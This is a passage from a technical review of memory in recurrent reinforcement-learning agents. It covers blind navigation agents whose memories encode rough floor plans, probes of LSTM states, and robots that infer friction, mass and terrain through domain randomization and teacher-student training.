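For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues used a "Bug" algorithm, which heads straight for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall until it gets past. Its main difficulty is choosing whether to go left or right at the wall, so they gave it the better direction every time. With this help it always reached the goal, but its path efficiency was only 46. An agent with a depth camera, which another group had trained on a larger set of houses, succeeded 94.0% of the time with an efficiency of 83.0. Sight therefore seems to shorten the route considerably without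 making success more likely.

The blind agent also spends most of its time near walls, although its reward favours direct routes. Wijmans and colleagues suspected that it does this because it doesn't know the house. To test this, they trained a separate agent in each of three houses, with coordinates fixed to the building instead of the starting point. These agents did not follow walls. In the house where they had trained, they reached the goal 100% of the time and took almost exactly the shortest path, with an efficiency of 99, but their success rate in new houses was 0%.

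In a house that never changes, the agent's position and goal determine the best move, so nothing that matters is hidden. Training can store the floor plan in the network's weights. In an unseen house, the weights can contain only general knowledge about houses, so the agent has to learn the details of that house during the episode and keep them in the memory vector.

### A thousand steps of history

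To find out how much of its history the agent uses, Wijmans and colleagues limited it to the last k observations. At each step, they set the memory vector to zero and rebuilt it from those observations alone. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000, and the agent travels 89 metres on average in that many steps.

The exact number is uncertain because the agent had never trained with a memory limit. With a limit of 100 steps, it acts as if the episode had begun 100 steps ago, somewhere in the middle of the house. Wijmans and colleagues therefore also trained agents with a fixed limit from the start. These did better than the original agent at the same limit, but even with 256 steps, the longest limit the researchers could feasibly train, they did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

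Each stretch of training experience was 256 steps long, so training could propagate errors back at most 256 steps. The agent still used observations from several hundred steps earlier. This fits earlier evidence that an LSTM can learn a method of storing information over short stretches and then use the same method over much longer ones.

### Reading collisions, floor plans and detours

A probe is a small model trained to read a given fact out of a network's activations. Wijmans and colleagues froze the agent and trained a linear probe to tell from the memory vector whether the last action had caused a collision. The probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's 3,072 numbers and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. It was right 98% of the time on new data, compared with 50% for random guessing.

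They then retrained the probe with a penalty that pushed most of its weights towards zero, and kept only the ten units with the largest weights. These ten units were enough for 96% accuracy. Plotted together, their values form four clusters, one of collisions, one of forward moves that met no obstacle, and two of turns. The agent has in effect learned to detect collisions from its position readings.

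Wijmans and colleagues used a larger decoding network to predict the floor plan from the agent's memory vector at the end of an episode. The network marked where a person could walk within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The average overlap with the true plan was 32.5%, measured as the area marked in both plans divided by the area marked in at least one. When they instead used the memory vector of an LSTM with random weights, moved along the same kind of path, the overlap was 12.5%, so training had clearly increased the amount of usable information about the layout.

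The decoded map is still rough, with an overlap of 32.5%, and it combines what the agent stored about this house with patterns the decoder learned from other houses. Where the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, which the agent had never touched, because in those other houses such walls tended to belong to corridors.

Another decoder estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For a point 100 steps back, it was off by 1.0 metre on average, compared with 3.2 metres when it was given a memory vector from an unrelated episode. It did worse when the agent had been on a detour, a stretch of path that looped back to roughly its own starting point. Of 216 episodes that the researchers labelled by hand, 62% contained at least one detour, and the average detour lasted 101 steps.

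Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours and keeps what it needs to reach the goal. This would make sense, since an agent that has left a dead end needs to remember not to go back in, but doesn't need to remember the path it took inside. But a decoder's failure to find information is weaker evidence than its success, because the information may be present in a form that this decoder can't extract.

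The floor-plan test was inconclusive for an agent with a depth camera. The untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one on overlap (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained network scored higher on a measure that gives equal weight to walkable and blocked areas (61.8% against 53.1%). An agent that can see the room may have little need to store a detailed plan of it.

### Moving one agent's memory into another

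In their most informative experiment, Wijmans and colleagues gave one blind agent's memory to another. The first agent walked from its start to the goal, and they saved its final memory vector. A second blind agent, with the same design but its own weights, then started from the same place with that vector as its initial memory instead of zeros. They trained the second agent on the same task with the same reward and tested it in houses new to both agents. Any information it had about a house's layout at its first step had to come from the saved vector.

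The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first. This 22-point difference overstates the transplant's benefit, partly because the test left out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent never reached the goal. Excluding those episodes would raise the first agent's score to about 66. A fairer comparison is with second agents that had the same training but whose memory started as zeros or as the memory vector of a random-weight LSTM that had followed the same path. The agent with the transplanted memory outperformed both by 13 points in efficiency and 4 points in success rate. The random network's memory was no better than zeros, so the benefit came from what the first agent had learned to store.

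The second agent improved on the first mainly by skipping its detours. It also walked through places the first agent had never visited, for instance by cutting diagonally across a room whose edges the first agent had followed. This effect was small on average. In episodes where the first agent had taken a relatively inefficient path, the second agent's path was 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, little more than the length of one forward step.

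The transplant helped the second agent just as much when it had to walk from the goal back to the start, whereas a memory of the route as a list of moves would be most useful for repeating the route in the same order. Wijmans and colleagues also removed the second agent's position and heading readings and trained it to navigate using only the transplanted memory and its own last action. It could often still complete trips of up to five metres.

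"Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents" calls the agent's memory a map in the sense that it supports shortcuts. The paper does not claim that the agent can locate itself on this map from an unknown starting point, as some definitions of a cognitive map in animals require. A real robot would face a harder task, because in these experiments the agent's sensor readings were perfect, the floors were flat, and every episode began with an empty memory.

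### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe proves that a model of the probe's kind can extract a fact from the memory vector, but not that the agent uses the fact. Even a recurrent network with random weights retains traces of its inputs, and no part of the agent need depend on them. The collision probe would work equally well if the agent's later layers ignored the ten units.

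Limiting the agent's history is a different kind of test because it changes the memory and measures how the agent behaves. It shows that the agent uses observations from hundreds of steps ago, but not which facts it takes from them. The transplant gives stronger evidence about what the memory contains. The trained and control versions of the second agent differ only in their starting vector and what they learned to do with it, so the shorter paths must depend on information in that vector.

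Even the transplant doesn't show exactly what the first agent did with its memory. The second agent was trained to use the transplanted vector, and may have learned to extract facts that the first agent stored but never used. A direct test would be to change the ten collision units while the first agent is walking. If the agent then turned away from a wall that wasn't there, those units would be part of how it avoids obstacles.

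OpenAI Five, an earlier and much larger project, was a system of five LSTM networks that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks as probes to predict later events, such as which enemy building the team would attack, from the system's memory vectors.

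The target for each prediction was 1 just before the event and shrank with every step further back:

yₜ = max(γ yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ is slightly less than 1. The system trained on pieces of the game about 34 seconds long, and many events happened after a piece had ended. At the end of each piece, the system therefore used the predictor's current estimate in place of the unknown future, much as Q-learning does with its predicted returns.

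The predictors could often identify a target 30 to 90 seconds before the attack. In a match against the world champions, OG, in April 2019, they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was in position. They also made mistakes, often because of what the opponents did. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower, then dropped the prediction when an enemy came to defend the tower. In another scene, they predicted the death of a character that narrowly escaped.

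Raiman and colleagues take this as evidence of planning. The time spans are striking because training passed the error back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. But the memory vector also contains information about the present situation, from which an experienced spectator can often guess where a team is heading. The researchers did not compare their predictors with ones that read the game's observations directly, so we can't tell whether the predictors detected a stored plan or a situation that makes one move likely.

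In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the predictor of the chance of winning passed a small part of its error back into the LSTM it was reading, so training slightly encouraged the LSTM to store information useful for that prediction. The other predictors passed no error back. Wijmans and colleagues likewise passed no error from their probes or second agents back to the original agent.

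### Landmarks that shift when the robot turns

The blind agent had the advantage that its coordinates always referred to its starting point, so the location of a wall stayed correct however the agent moved afterwards. When a robot with a camera stores locations relative to itself, every turn changes all of their coordinates. For example, a pillar two metres ahead of the robot is two metres to its right after the robot turns left.

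*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Frivik et al., 2025) tested whether recurrent networks can keep up with such changes. A simulated robot moved at random and observed landmarks, each with coordinates relative to the robot and a label of 0 or 1. The network also received the robot's exact movement at every step. At the end, the network had to recall all the labels in order and give each landmark's position as seen from the robot's final location.

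The LSTM and the GRU recalled every label correctly but located the landmarks inaccurately, especially those they had observed early on. S4 and Mamba, two newer kinds of recurrent network known for remembering over long spans, located the landmarks even less accurately. A network can evidently remember the order of events well without remembering locations accurately.

The mathematics of turning suggests why. If the robot turns left by an angle θ, a landmark with x metres ahead of it and y metres to its left now has the coordinates

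x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

Each term multiplies a stored number by one that depends on the latest input. An LSTM computes its candidate by adding the weighted input to the weighted memory, so this step cannot directly form such products. Its gates do multiply, but each gate only scales a single number by a factor between 0 and 1, which cannot mix x with y or reverse a sign. A linear recurrent unit rotates its contents by the same angle at every step, whichever way the robot turns. A large enough network can approximate the products, but it has to learn to do so from examples.

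Yang and colleagues add one multiplication to the LSTM. Their spatially enhanced recurrent unit computes

sₜ = W_s xₜ + b_s

zₜ = tanh(sₜ ⊙ (W_z xₜ + R_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z))

where xₜ is again the network's whole input, and z is the candidate for new content, as in the standard LSTM. The matrix R_z mixes the stored numbers, and the factor sₜ scales the result by an amount that depends on the current input and can be negative. This was enough to keep the errors low for early and late landmarks alike, and the network still recalled all the labels.

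In simulated navigation with a forward-facing depth camera, Yang and colleagues report that the new unit performed 23.5% better than existing recurrent networks, 29.6% better than a method that builds an explicit map, and 105.0% better than one that stacks past observations. The network learned the order of things faster than it learned their locations, so the researchers needed extra measures in training to stop it from settling early on a strategy that used only the order.

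These findings help explain the mixed results from the sighted agent of Wijmans and colleagues. A depth image shows distances relative to the camera, so storing a floor plan from such images requires the kind of conversion that an LSTM learns poorly. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) instead arranges a walking robot's memory by location, so that the robot's position determines where new information is stored.

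### A belief or a value gradient?

The blind agent remembers collisions and a rough floor plan, and forgets much of the rest. Several theories could explain why. In the standard one, the memory vector approximates the belief, a sufficient summary of the history. In a newer one, the vector represents how the agent's future cost would change if its situation were slightly different.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested the standard theory in environments whose rules they knew, so they could compute the belief and compare it with the memory vector. They trained an LSTM, a GRU and three other gated networks with recurrent Q-learning. Throughout training, they estimated the mutual information between the memory vector m and the belief b:

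I(m; b) = E[log₂ (p(m, b) / (p(m) p(b)))]

The average is over the situations that the agent encounters. If m and b are independent, p(m, b) equals p(m) p(b), so the logarithm is zero and the vector contains no information about the belief. Each additional bit is equivalent to the answer to one yes-or-no question about the belief, where both answers are equally likely. To estimate this quantity, Lambrechts and colleagues trained a separate network to tell true pairs of m and b from shuffled ones. The better the network does this, the more information m and b must share. Unlike a linear probe, this method can detect information in almost any form, but it still cannot show that the agent uses that information.

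In a T-maze with a corridor of 50 steps, the information and the return rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlations were between 0.53 and 0.60 in a longer maze, a maze with random movements, and two hill-climbing tasks. The LSTM was often the weakest network by both measures, despite its success in Bakker's T-maze. However, all the networks shared settings that the researchers had mostly fixed in advance, and these may not have suited the LSTM.

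Part of the correlation may arise because training improves many things at once. The T-maze also shows how the total number of bits can mislead. The maze has 51 positions and two possible signs, which makes 102 states, so specifying the exact state takes log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. But the position alone accounts for log₂ 51 ≈ 5.67 bits, so a memory vector could score well above 5 bits and still lack the one bit that the agent needs at the junction.

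The agent doesn't need to know its position in the corridor to choose a move, since it should always go east. But a network trained by Q-learning does need to know its position, because it has to predict the discounted return, which rises as the goal gets closer. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that predicting returns generally takes a richer summary than choosing actions.

The experiments also included variables that changed at random and had no effect on the reward, but that the agent could partly observe. A full belief would include these variables. As training went on, the memory vectors of most networks contained more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part, and this continued even after the agent had reached the best possible return. The network thus learns to keep something closer to the part of the belief that affects reward than to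 the full belief.

In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) propose a way to identify this part in tasks with continuous movement. Let V(x) be the lowest total cost the agent can achieve from state x. Its gradient, λ = ∇V(x), measures how fast that cost changes with each component of the state. For example, if V(x) = 3x², the gradient at x = 2 is 12, so a small increase in x raises the cost by about 12 times the size of the increase.

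Suppose the state changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the action, f describes how the state moves by itself, and g describes how the action affects it. The agent pays a cost q(x) for being in state x and ½uᵀRu for its action. Pontryagin's minimum principle, a classical result in control theory, then gives the best action as

u = −R⁻¹ g(x)ᵀ λ

The agent pushes in the direction that lowers its future cost, and less hard when pushing is expensive. It needs λ, and g wherever g varies, but no other facts about the state. Over time, λ changes according to

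λ̇ = −∇q(x) − (∇ẋ) λ

where ∇ẋ collects the effects of small changes in the state on its rate of change. For a given state and action, this equation is linear in λ apart from an added term, even if the environment is not linear. A linear recurrent unit updates its memory vector by a rule of the same form. Leeftink and colleagues therefore argue that the memory vector can play the role of λ. The LSTM and the GRU don't have this form, because their gates depend on the old memory vector in a nonlinear way.

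The two theories overlap. In a linear environment with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the memory vector that Leeftink and colleagues derive is the value gradient P x̂, where x̂ is the mean of the belief and P is a fixed, invertible matrix. Anyone who knows P can calculate either the gradient or x̂ from the other, so no probe could be used to tell which of them a network stores. Leeftink and colleagues call the two readings "nested rather than opposed", since the belief determines what information is available and the gradient determines which part of it the action requires.

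To find a difference, they used a nonlinear task where the agent must calm an oscillating system but sees only one of its two variables. They calculated 500 optimal trajectories and the true value gradients. They then trained agents with PPO and fitted a linear probe to predict the gradient from each agent's memory vector. A linear probe given the true state explained 87.0% of the variation in the gradient, which is the ceiling for a memory that holds only a perfect copy of the state.

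The researchers also trained agents with an additional loss that pushed the memory vector to contain the gradient of the critic's predicted return. The table gives the share of variation that linear probes explained for four of the six networks tested. S6 is a linear memory whose update depends on the current input.

| Network | Gradient, reward only | State, reward only | Gradient, extra loss | State, extra loss |
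|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.932 | 0.971 |
| GRU | 0.870 | 0.929 | 0.950 | 0.985 |
| Linear recurrent unit | 0.865 | 0.947 | 0.867 | 0.932 |
| S6 | 0.909 | 0.959 | 0.920 | 0.974 |

When the networks were trained on reward alone, only S6 clearly exceeded the ceiling, the GRU and the linear recurrent unit were close to it, and the LSTM was well below. Leeftink and colleagues recalculated this ceiling for the states that each agent visited. Ordinary training therefore does not usually produce a memory that resembles a value gradient more than an estimate of the state. With the extra loss, every network except the linear recurrent unit clearly exceeded the ceiling. The LSTM gained the most and the GRU reached the highest value, although neither belongs to the class of networks that the theory describes.

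Exceeding the ceiling is also limited evidence that the memory represents a value gradient. A memory vector that contained the state and its cube, for example, could exceed it without representing the gradient, because a linear probe can combine the two into a curve. Nonlinear networks routinely compute many such functions. A useful control would test whether the probes read the gradient more accurately than other nonlinear functions of the state that are irrelevant to the best action.

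The extra loss also raised returns in simulated running and walking tasks. The value gradient is therefore a promising training signal, but this result is only weak evidence of what agents store without it. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest an alternative signal, which would reward the network when its memory carries more information about the belief. Comparing the two on the same tasks would show whether the gradient has a particular advantage or whether any good signal about the hidden state helps.

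The two papers also studied different kinds of network. Lambrechts and colleagues' networks predict returns, while Leeftink and colleagues' actors only choose actions and a separate critic predicts returns. A simple task could show how much this difference matters. Suppose the agent sees a number at the start of each episode and receives that amount as a bonus at the end, whatever it does. The number is part of the belief, and a network that predicts returns must remember it. But it does not affect the best action or the value gradient, so an actor with its own memory could drop it. If training made the number harder to read from the actor's memory but not from the critic's, a full belief would be a poor description of what the actor stores.

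That result would also be compatible with a memory that keeps just the relevant part of the belief. Distinguishing this from a value gradient requires a task in which the best action depends on uncertainty, as in the tiger problem. Suppose a robot can stop to measure its position precisely, and two histories lead to the same best estimate, one with a small margin of error and the other with a large one. The robot should move on after the first history and measure after the second. The value gradient at the estimated position is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which action to take. A probe could check whether the robot's memory vector contains the margin of error. Changing that part of the vector and watching whether the robot now stops to measure would show whether the robot uses this information.

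## Robots that infer friction, load and terrain from their own motion

The blind agent detected walls by comparing its commands with its position readings. A physical robot can infer other hidden facts similarly. If a finger pushes a block and the block moves less than usual, the block may be heavy or the surface rough. If a foot sinks below the expected ground level, the ground is soft. Each clue is weak evidence, and the sensors may not show it again, so the robot needs memory to combine several.

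Reinforcement learning usually takes far more experience than a real robot can collect, so engineers train the agent in a simulator. No simulator matches the real robot exactly, and a common remedy adds a lot of hidden state to training.

### Randomized physics as hidden state

Domain randomization trains an agent in many versions of the simulator, in the hope that the real robot will resemble one of them. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values for properties such as friction, masses, sizes and delays, and doesn't show them to the agent.

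Call these values λ. They are hidden state, because the probability of the next state, T(s′ | s, a, λ), depends on them. If λ stays fixed during the episode and the agent can see the rest of the state, the belief update from the first section reduces to

b′(λ) ∝ T(s′ | s, a, λ) · b(λ)

so every movement is evidence about λ. Suppose a block is equally likely to be on a rough or a slippery surface, and a certain push makes it slide 20% of the time on the rough surface and 80% of the time on the slippery one. After one slide, the belief that the surface is slippery is 0.8. After three slides in a row, it is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 0.98. The agent in the tiger problem had to pay for each sound, but the robot gets this evidence from pushes that it would make anyway.

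A memoryless agent can't combine information from the slides, so it has to find one way of pushing that works tolerably on both surfaces. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) compared several networks on a pushing task with a real Fetch robot arm. Randomizing the dynamics made a memoryless network more robust, but the network still could not do the task consistently. An LSTM and a network given its recent history as input did about equally well in simulation, and the LSTM did better on the real arm.

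OpenAI used the same approach in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), where a five-fingered robot hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. In a simulator with fixed physics, an LSTM and a memoryless network learned the task equally well and fast. With randomized physics, the LSTM did better. On the real hand, the LSTM reached a median of 13 targets in a row before dropping the block or running out of time, compared with 3.5 for a memoryless policy. Randomizing the physics increased the simulated experience needed to learn the task from about 3 years to about 100.

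The comparison on the real hand is weaker than it looks, because the researchers ran only ten trials per network, at different times. When OpenAI reran the same LSTM policy for its 2019 paper, on a hand it had since modified, the mean fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0. The memoryless policies had averaged 4.7 and 4.6 in 2018, so changing the robot can matter as much as changing the network. The simulated comparison avoids this problem, but it shows only one training run per network.

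The evidence for randomization is better, because the researchers alternated those trials on the same hand. The median was 13 with all randomizations, 2 without randomized physics, and 0 without any randomization.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) applied the method to an object that is harder to manipulate. An ordinary solver program chooses the moves that solve the cube, and the neural network only carries them out. Each move is either a 90-degree rotation of the top face or a flip that brings another face to the top.

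The policy is an LSTM with 1,024 units that controls 20 joints and acts every 0.08 seconds. It receives the goal and noisy estimates of the positions of the fingertips and the cube, but not the cube's size, mass or friction. The critic, a second LSTM, also receives the exact state of the simulation. The real robot needs only the policy, so it can run without that state.

In the 2018 project, engineers spent months adjusting the ranges of the random values by hand. Akkaya and colleagues automated this with a method called automatic domain randomization, which starts from a single simulator calibrated to the real hand and then widens the range of each value separately. In half of the episodes, the program sets one value to one end of its range and records how many moves the agent completes. After 240 such episodes at that end, it widens the range slightly if the average is at least 20 moves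 and narrows it if the average is 10 or fewer. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres. Over several months, the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

The researchers tested each policy on the real hand in ten trials. The hand started with a solved cube and had to apply a fixed scramble of 43 moves, which the researchers considered as difficult as solving the cube from that scramble. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, took too long over a move, or completed 50 moves.

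| Training | How the system tracked the cube's faces | Mean moves completed | At least half of the scramble | Whole scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
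| Automatic ranges, months, widest | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy completed the whole scramble in two of ten trials, and only with a cube that contained sensors. The first two rows can be compared fairly because both policies trained for the same time with the same computing power. The later policies had wider ranges but also much more training, so the table doesn't separate the two effects. Policies with wider ranges also did better in a similar experiment with the block, but those policies differed in training time too.

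None of these policies lacked a memory, so the success rates don't show what the memory contributed.

### Erasing the memory and changing the physics

To find out whether the policy learns about the physics during a trial, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials for each of several tests, using only flips. If it does learn, later flips should take less time than earlier ones. The first flip took the longest, and the average then fell by about 1.6 seconds, to roughly 4 seconds per flip. The network's weights stayed fixed throughout, so any learning had to take place in the memory vector.

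These averages include only trials that reached 50 flips. In the most difficult simulators, the hand drops the cube early. If those trials were included, only the easier simulators would remain at later flips, and the average would improve even if the policy learned nothing. But excluding them means that the curves describe only conditions in which the policy did well.

The first flips could also be slow because the cube starts in a random position, so in one test the researchers erased the memory vector after the 10th and the 30th flip without changing the cube, the hand or the physics. The time per flip jumped, then fell again as the policy rebuilt its memory. The jump was smaller than the initial delay, and the policy hardly ever failed after the reset, probably because the cube was already in a good position. The loss of memory must have caused the slowdown, but the policy did not necessarily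 slow down because it lost information about the physics, since the reset also erased short-term information such as how fast the cube was moving.

In another test, the researchers kept the memory vector but changed the physics after the same flips. The time per flip again rose and then fell, and there were more failures than after the memory reset. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy was still acting as if the old physics applied. An outdated memory could therefore cause more failures than an empty one.

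The additional failures may have another cause. A simulator still running after ten flips is probably easier than average, and the change replaced it with a new random draw, so failures would increase even with an ideal memory. Erasing the memory at the moment the physics changed would have shown how much of the increase came from outdated information.

In the third test, one joint of the hand stopped working. Failures jumped, then gradually became less common as the policy adapted, but its performance never quite matched that in trials where the joint had been broken from the start. The memory may have been slow to overwrite what it had stored about the intact hand, or the policy may have had fewer flips in which to learn about the broken joint.

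Akkaya and colleagues also noticed that the real hand dropped the cube more often early in a trial or after struggling with one face for a while. They suspected that the memory had lost information needed for flips because the cube had barely moved for several seconds, but they did not measure this.

### Size, mass and other properties in the memory

Akkaya and colleagues found more direct evidence that the memory vector contains information about physical properties. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict from this vector whether a property was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, the probes did little better than guessing. Within seconds, they were right more than 80% of the time about the cube's size, but only 50% to 60% of the time about its mass. The policy for the plain block stored more information about mass, perhaps because it tosses the block to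 turn it, whereas the Rubik's cube policy turns the cube slowly.

Another probe classified the cube's size into one of eight ranges. With pure guessing, the uncertainty would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It fell to about 2 bits and stayed there, which is equivalent to narrowing eight equally likely ranges down to four. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy stores only as much information as it needs. The plateau could also mean that the noisy position estimates don't reveal the size more precisely, or that the probe couldn't extract everything in the memory.

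Policies trained on wider ranges of physical parameters also seemed to store more information about them. Accuracy in predicting the block's size rose from 68% for the policy with the narrowest ranges to 83% for the one with the widest. This supports the idea that varied physics teaches a network to identify the physics, provided that the researchers probed all the policies on the same range of sizes, because a wider range would make large blocks easier to tell from small ones.

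### A teacher that sees everything

The hand's policy had to learn from reward both how to move the cube and what to remember about it. These skills can also be taught separately, as Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) did for the four-legged robot ANYmal in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. ANYmal senses the terrain with cameras or a laser scanner, and its own joints and body through proprioception.

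First, they used PPO to train a teacher in simulation. The teacher receives privileged information, which is available in the simulator but not on the real robot. This information includes the exact terrain heights, the friction at each foot, the contact forces and any outside pushes on the body. The teacher has almost nothing to infer, so it can be an ordinary network without a memory vector.

They then trained a student to produce the teacher's actions without this information. At each step, the student receives joint angles and speeds, the orientation and velocity of the body, recent joint commands, and 52 terrain heights around each foot. The heights come from a map the robot builds from camera or laser data. During training, they added noise to the heights. The student does not receive contact forces or friction.

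The student's core is a belief encoder built around a GRU. Let pₜ be the proprioception, eₜ the features computed from the noisy heights, and mₜ the memory vector. The encoder computes

(vₜ, mₜ) = GRU(pₜ, eₜ, mₜ₋₁)

αₜ = σ(g₁(vₜ))

bₜ = g₂(vₜ) + αₜ ⊙ eₜ

where vₜ is the GRU's output and g₁ and g₂ are small networks. The result, bₜ, goes to the layers that choose the action, along with the proprioception. Miki and colleagues call bₜ a belief state, but it is a learned set of 120 numbers, not a list of probabilities.

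The numbers in αₜ are gates like those of an LSTM. Height features pass directly into bₜ when the gates are near 1, but when they are near 0 the terrain estimate has to come from g₂(vₜ), which combines proprioception with memory. The gates depend on the GRU's output, so earlier footsteps can influence how much of the current map gets through. The map can still affect bₜ when the gates are closed, because the GRU also receives eₜ.

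Training minimises

‖a − a*‖² + 0.5 ‖x̂ − x‖²

where a is the student's action and a* the teacher's in the same situation. The vector x contains the true heights and the privileged information, and x̂ is a decoder's attempt to reconstruct them from bₜ. The first term makes the student imitate the teacher. The second, the reconstruction loss, encourages the encoder to keep facts about the ground and the forces on the robot even when they barely affect the current action. The student's own actions move the simulated robot during this training, so it also learns what to do after its own mistakes.

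Miki and colleagues pass the error back through only ten time steps, or 0.2 seconds of walking. Both losses provide a target at every time step, so much of the feedback on what the student stores arrives immediately. The short window would be a severe limit if the student had to learn from a fall several seconds after a misstep.

### When snow looks like solid ground

In deep snow, the robot's depth sensors may record the top of the snow as the ground, but its legs sink below it. The student learned to handle such conflicts between sensors by training with artificial errors in its map. In 60% of cases, the training program added small errors, like those in a good map. In 30% it shifted the heights by large amounts, as happens on soft ground, and in 10% it made the map useless. It also shifted separate patches of terrain by different amounts to imitate the edge of a snowfield or tall vegetation.

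If the robot walks into 20 centimetres of snow that its map shows as firm ground, its foot sinks below the mapped surface. The student receives no contact-sensor signal, but the leg extends further than its recent commands would move it on firm ground, and the body may start to tilt.

A belief calculation shows how much one step can reveal. The training mix gives the map a 0.6 chance of being good at the start. Suppose a foot sinks this far on 1% of steps when the map is good and on 50% when it is bad. After the foot sinks, the belief that the map is good is

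0.6 × 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.03

The student doesn't compute this formula, and the 1% and 50% are only illustrative. But imitating a teacher that knows the true heights trains the student to respond similarly. After the foot sinks, the student should close the gate on the height features and estimate the ground from its leg positions. Memory matters again when the foot lifts, because a leg in the air provides no evidence about the ground below it.

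Miki and colleagues tested this indoors with a block of soft foam that looked solid to the sensors. They used the decoder to display the student's estimate of the terrain, which at first matched the top of the foam. When the foot sank in, the estimate quickly dropped and stayed low after the foot had left the foam. A transparent acrylic block produced the opposite error. The robot walked as if the floor were flat until it hit the block, and then the estimate rose.

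With its sensors completely covered, the robot also went up and down two stairs. Its foot hit the first stair, and it then adjusted its steps and climbed. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. On a slippery platform, the sliding feet disturbed the robot's estimate of its own position, which the map depends on. The student policy detected the low friction and relied on proprioception until the map became stable again.

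Simulated comparisons with simpler students support the use of both memory and the gate. Students without a recurrent network could not reconstruct the privileged information. With small errors in the map, the student with the gate matched the teacher's actions more closely than the one without it on all ten types of terrain. With large errors, the two performed similarly, which makes sense because the map then has little useful height information for the gate to let through. The differences were modest compared with the variation between samples, and the researchers report training only one student of each design.

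### Field tests

Miki and colleagues put the student on the real robot without further training. They report no falls in any deployment, including in forests, snow, stairs and caves. On Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, the robot walked a 2.2-kilometre loop with 120 metres of climbing and slopes of up to 38%. It reached the top in 31 minutes, compared with 35 on the official sign for hikers. It finished the loop in 78 minutes, compared with 76 in a hiking guide. It stopped only while people reattached a shoe and changed its batteries. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in underground environments, four robots used the same controller to cover more than 1,700 metres without falling.

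The researchers also compared the new controller with an earlier, blind one. The new controller reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while the blind one began to fail at 20 centimetres. On flat ground, the new controller walked at 1.2 metres per second and the blind one at 0.6. These tests measure the benefit of sight and of other differences between the controllers, rather than of memory. The field results show that the complete system is robust, but the foam test and the simulated comparisons are better evidence for what its memory does.

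More recent robots use similar designs. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) starts with a blind walking controller for a two-legged robot, an LSTM with two layers of 64 units. It then adds vision with a teacher that receives an exact height map and a student that uses four depth cameras. A camera shows only what is in front of it, so the recurrent student in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) also has to remember terrain that has moved out of view. *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026) covers an extreme case, a robot that walks backward with forward-facing cameras. In *SOLO* (2026), a humanoid robot reconstructs the terrain from recent depth images and joint readings, and an LSTM keeps a longer record of its movements. *LocoFormer* (2025) uses a long context to adapt a general-purpose walking controller.

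Engineers can also give the policy a direct estimate of a physical property. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) estimates changes in the mass properties of the robot's torso, such as those caused by a load, and feeds them to the policy. Engineers can check this estimate more easily than the contents of a memory vector. In *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026), the student's history encoder instead approximates the teacher's internal summary of the privileged information. *SleepWalking* (2026) warns that such methods may limit the student to what the teacher represents, and that the policy inherits any errors or omissions in the summary.

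### What a student cannot copy

A teacher can act on facts that the student has no way to infer. Suppose there is a pillar ahead and a hole hidden on one side of it. The teacher knows where the hole is and moves 30 centimetres to the other side. Nothing in the student's history reveals the hole, and each side is equally likely. The student minimises its expected squared error by choosing the average of the teacher's actions,

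a(H) = E[a* | H]

where H is the history. The average of +30 and −30 is 0, so the student walks into the pillar.

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls a teacher "inimitable" when the student can't reproduce its actions from what the student observes. According to *RAIL* (2026), this problem disappears if the teacher's additional observations provide no further information about its action once the student's observations are known. For a student with memory, the condition applies to the whole history instead of the current observation. Memory therefore helps with facts that past observations reveal, such as the friction under a foot that has just slipped, but not with a hole the robot has never touched. *RAIL* also notes that small errors can take the student into situations it doesn't know how to recover from.

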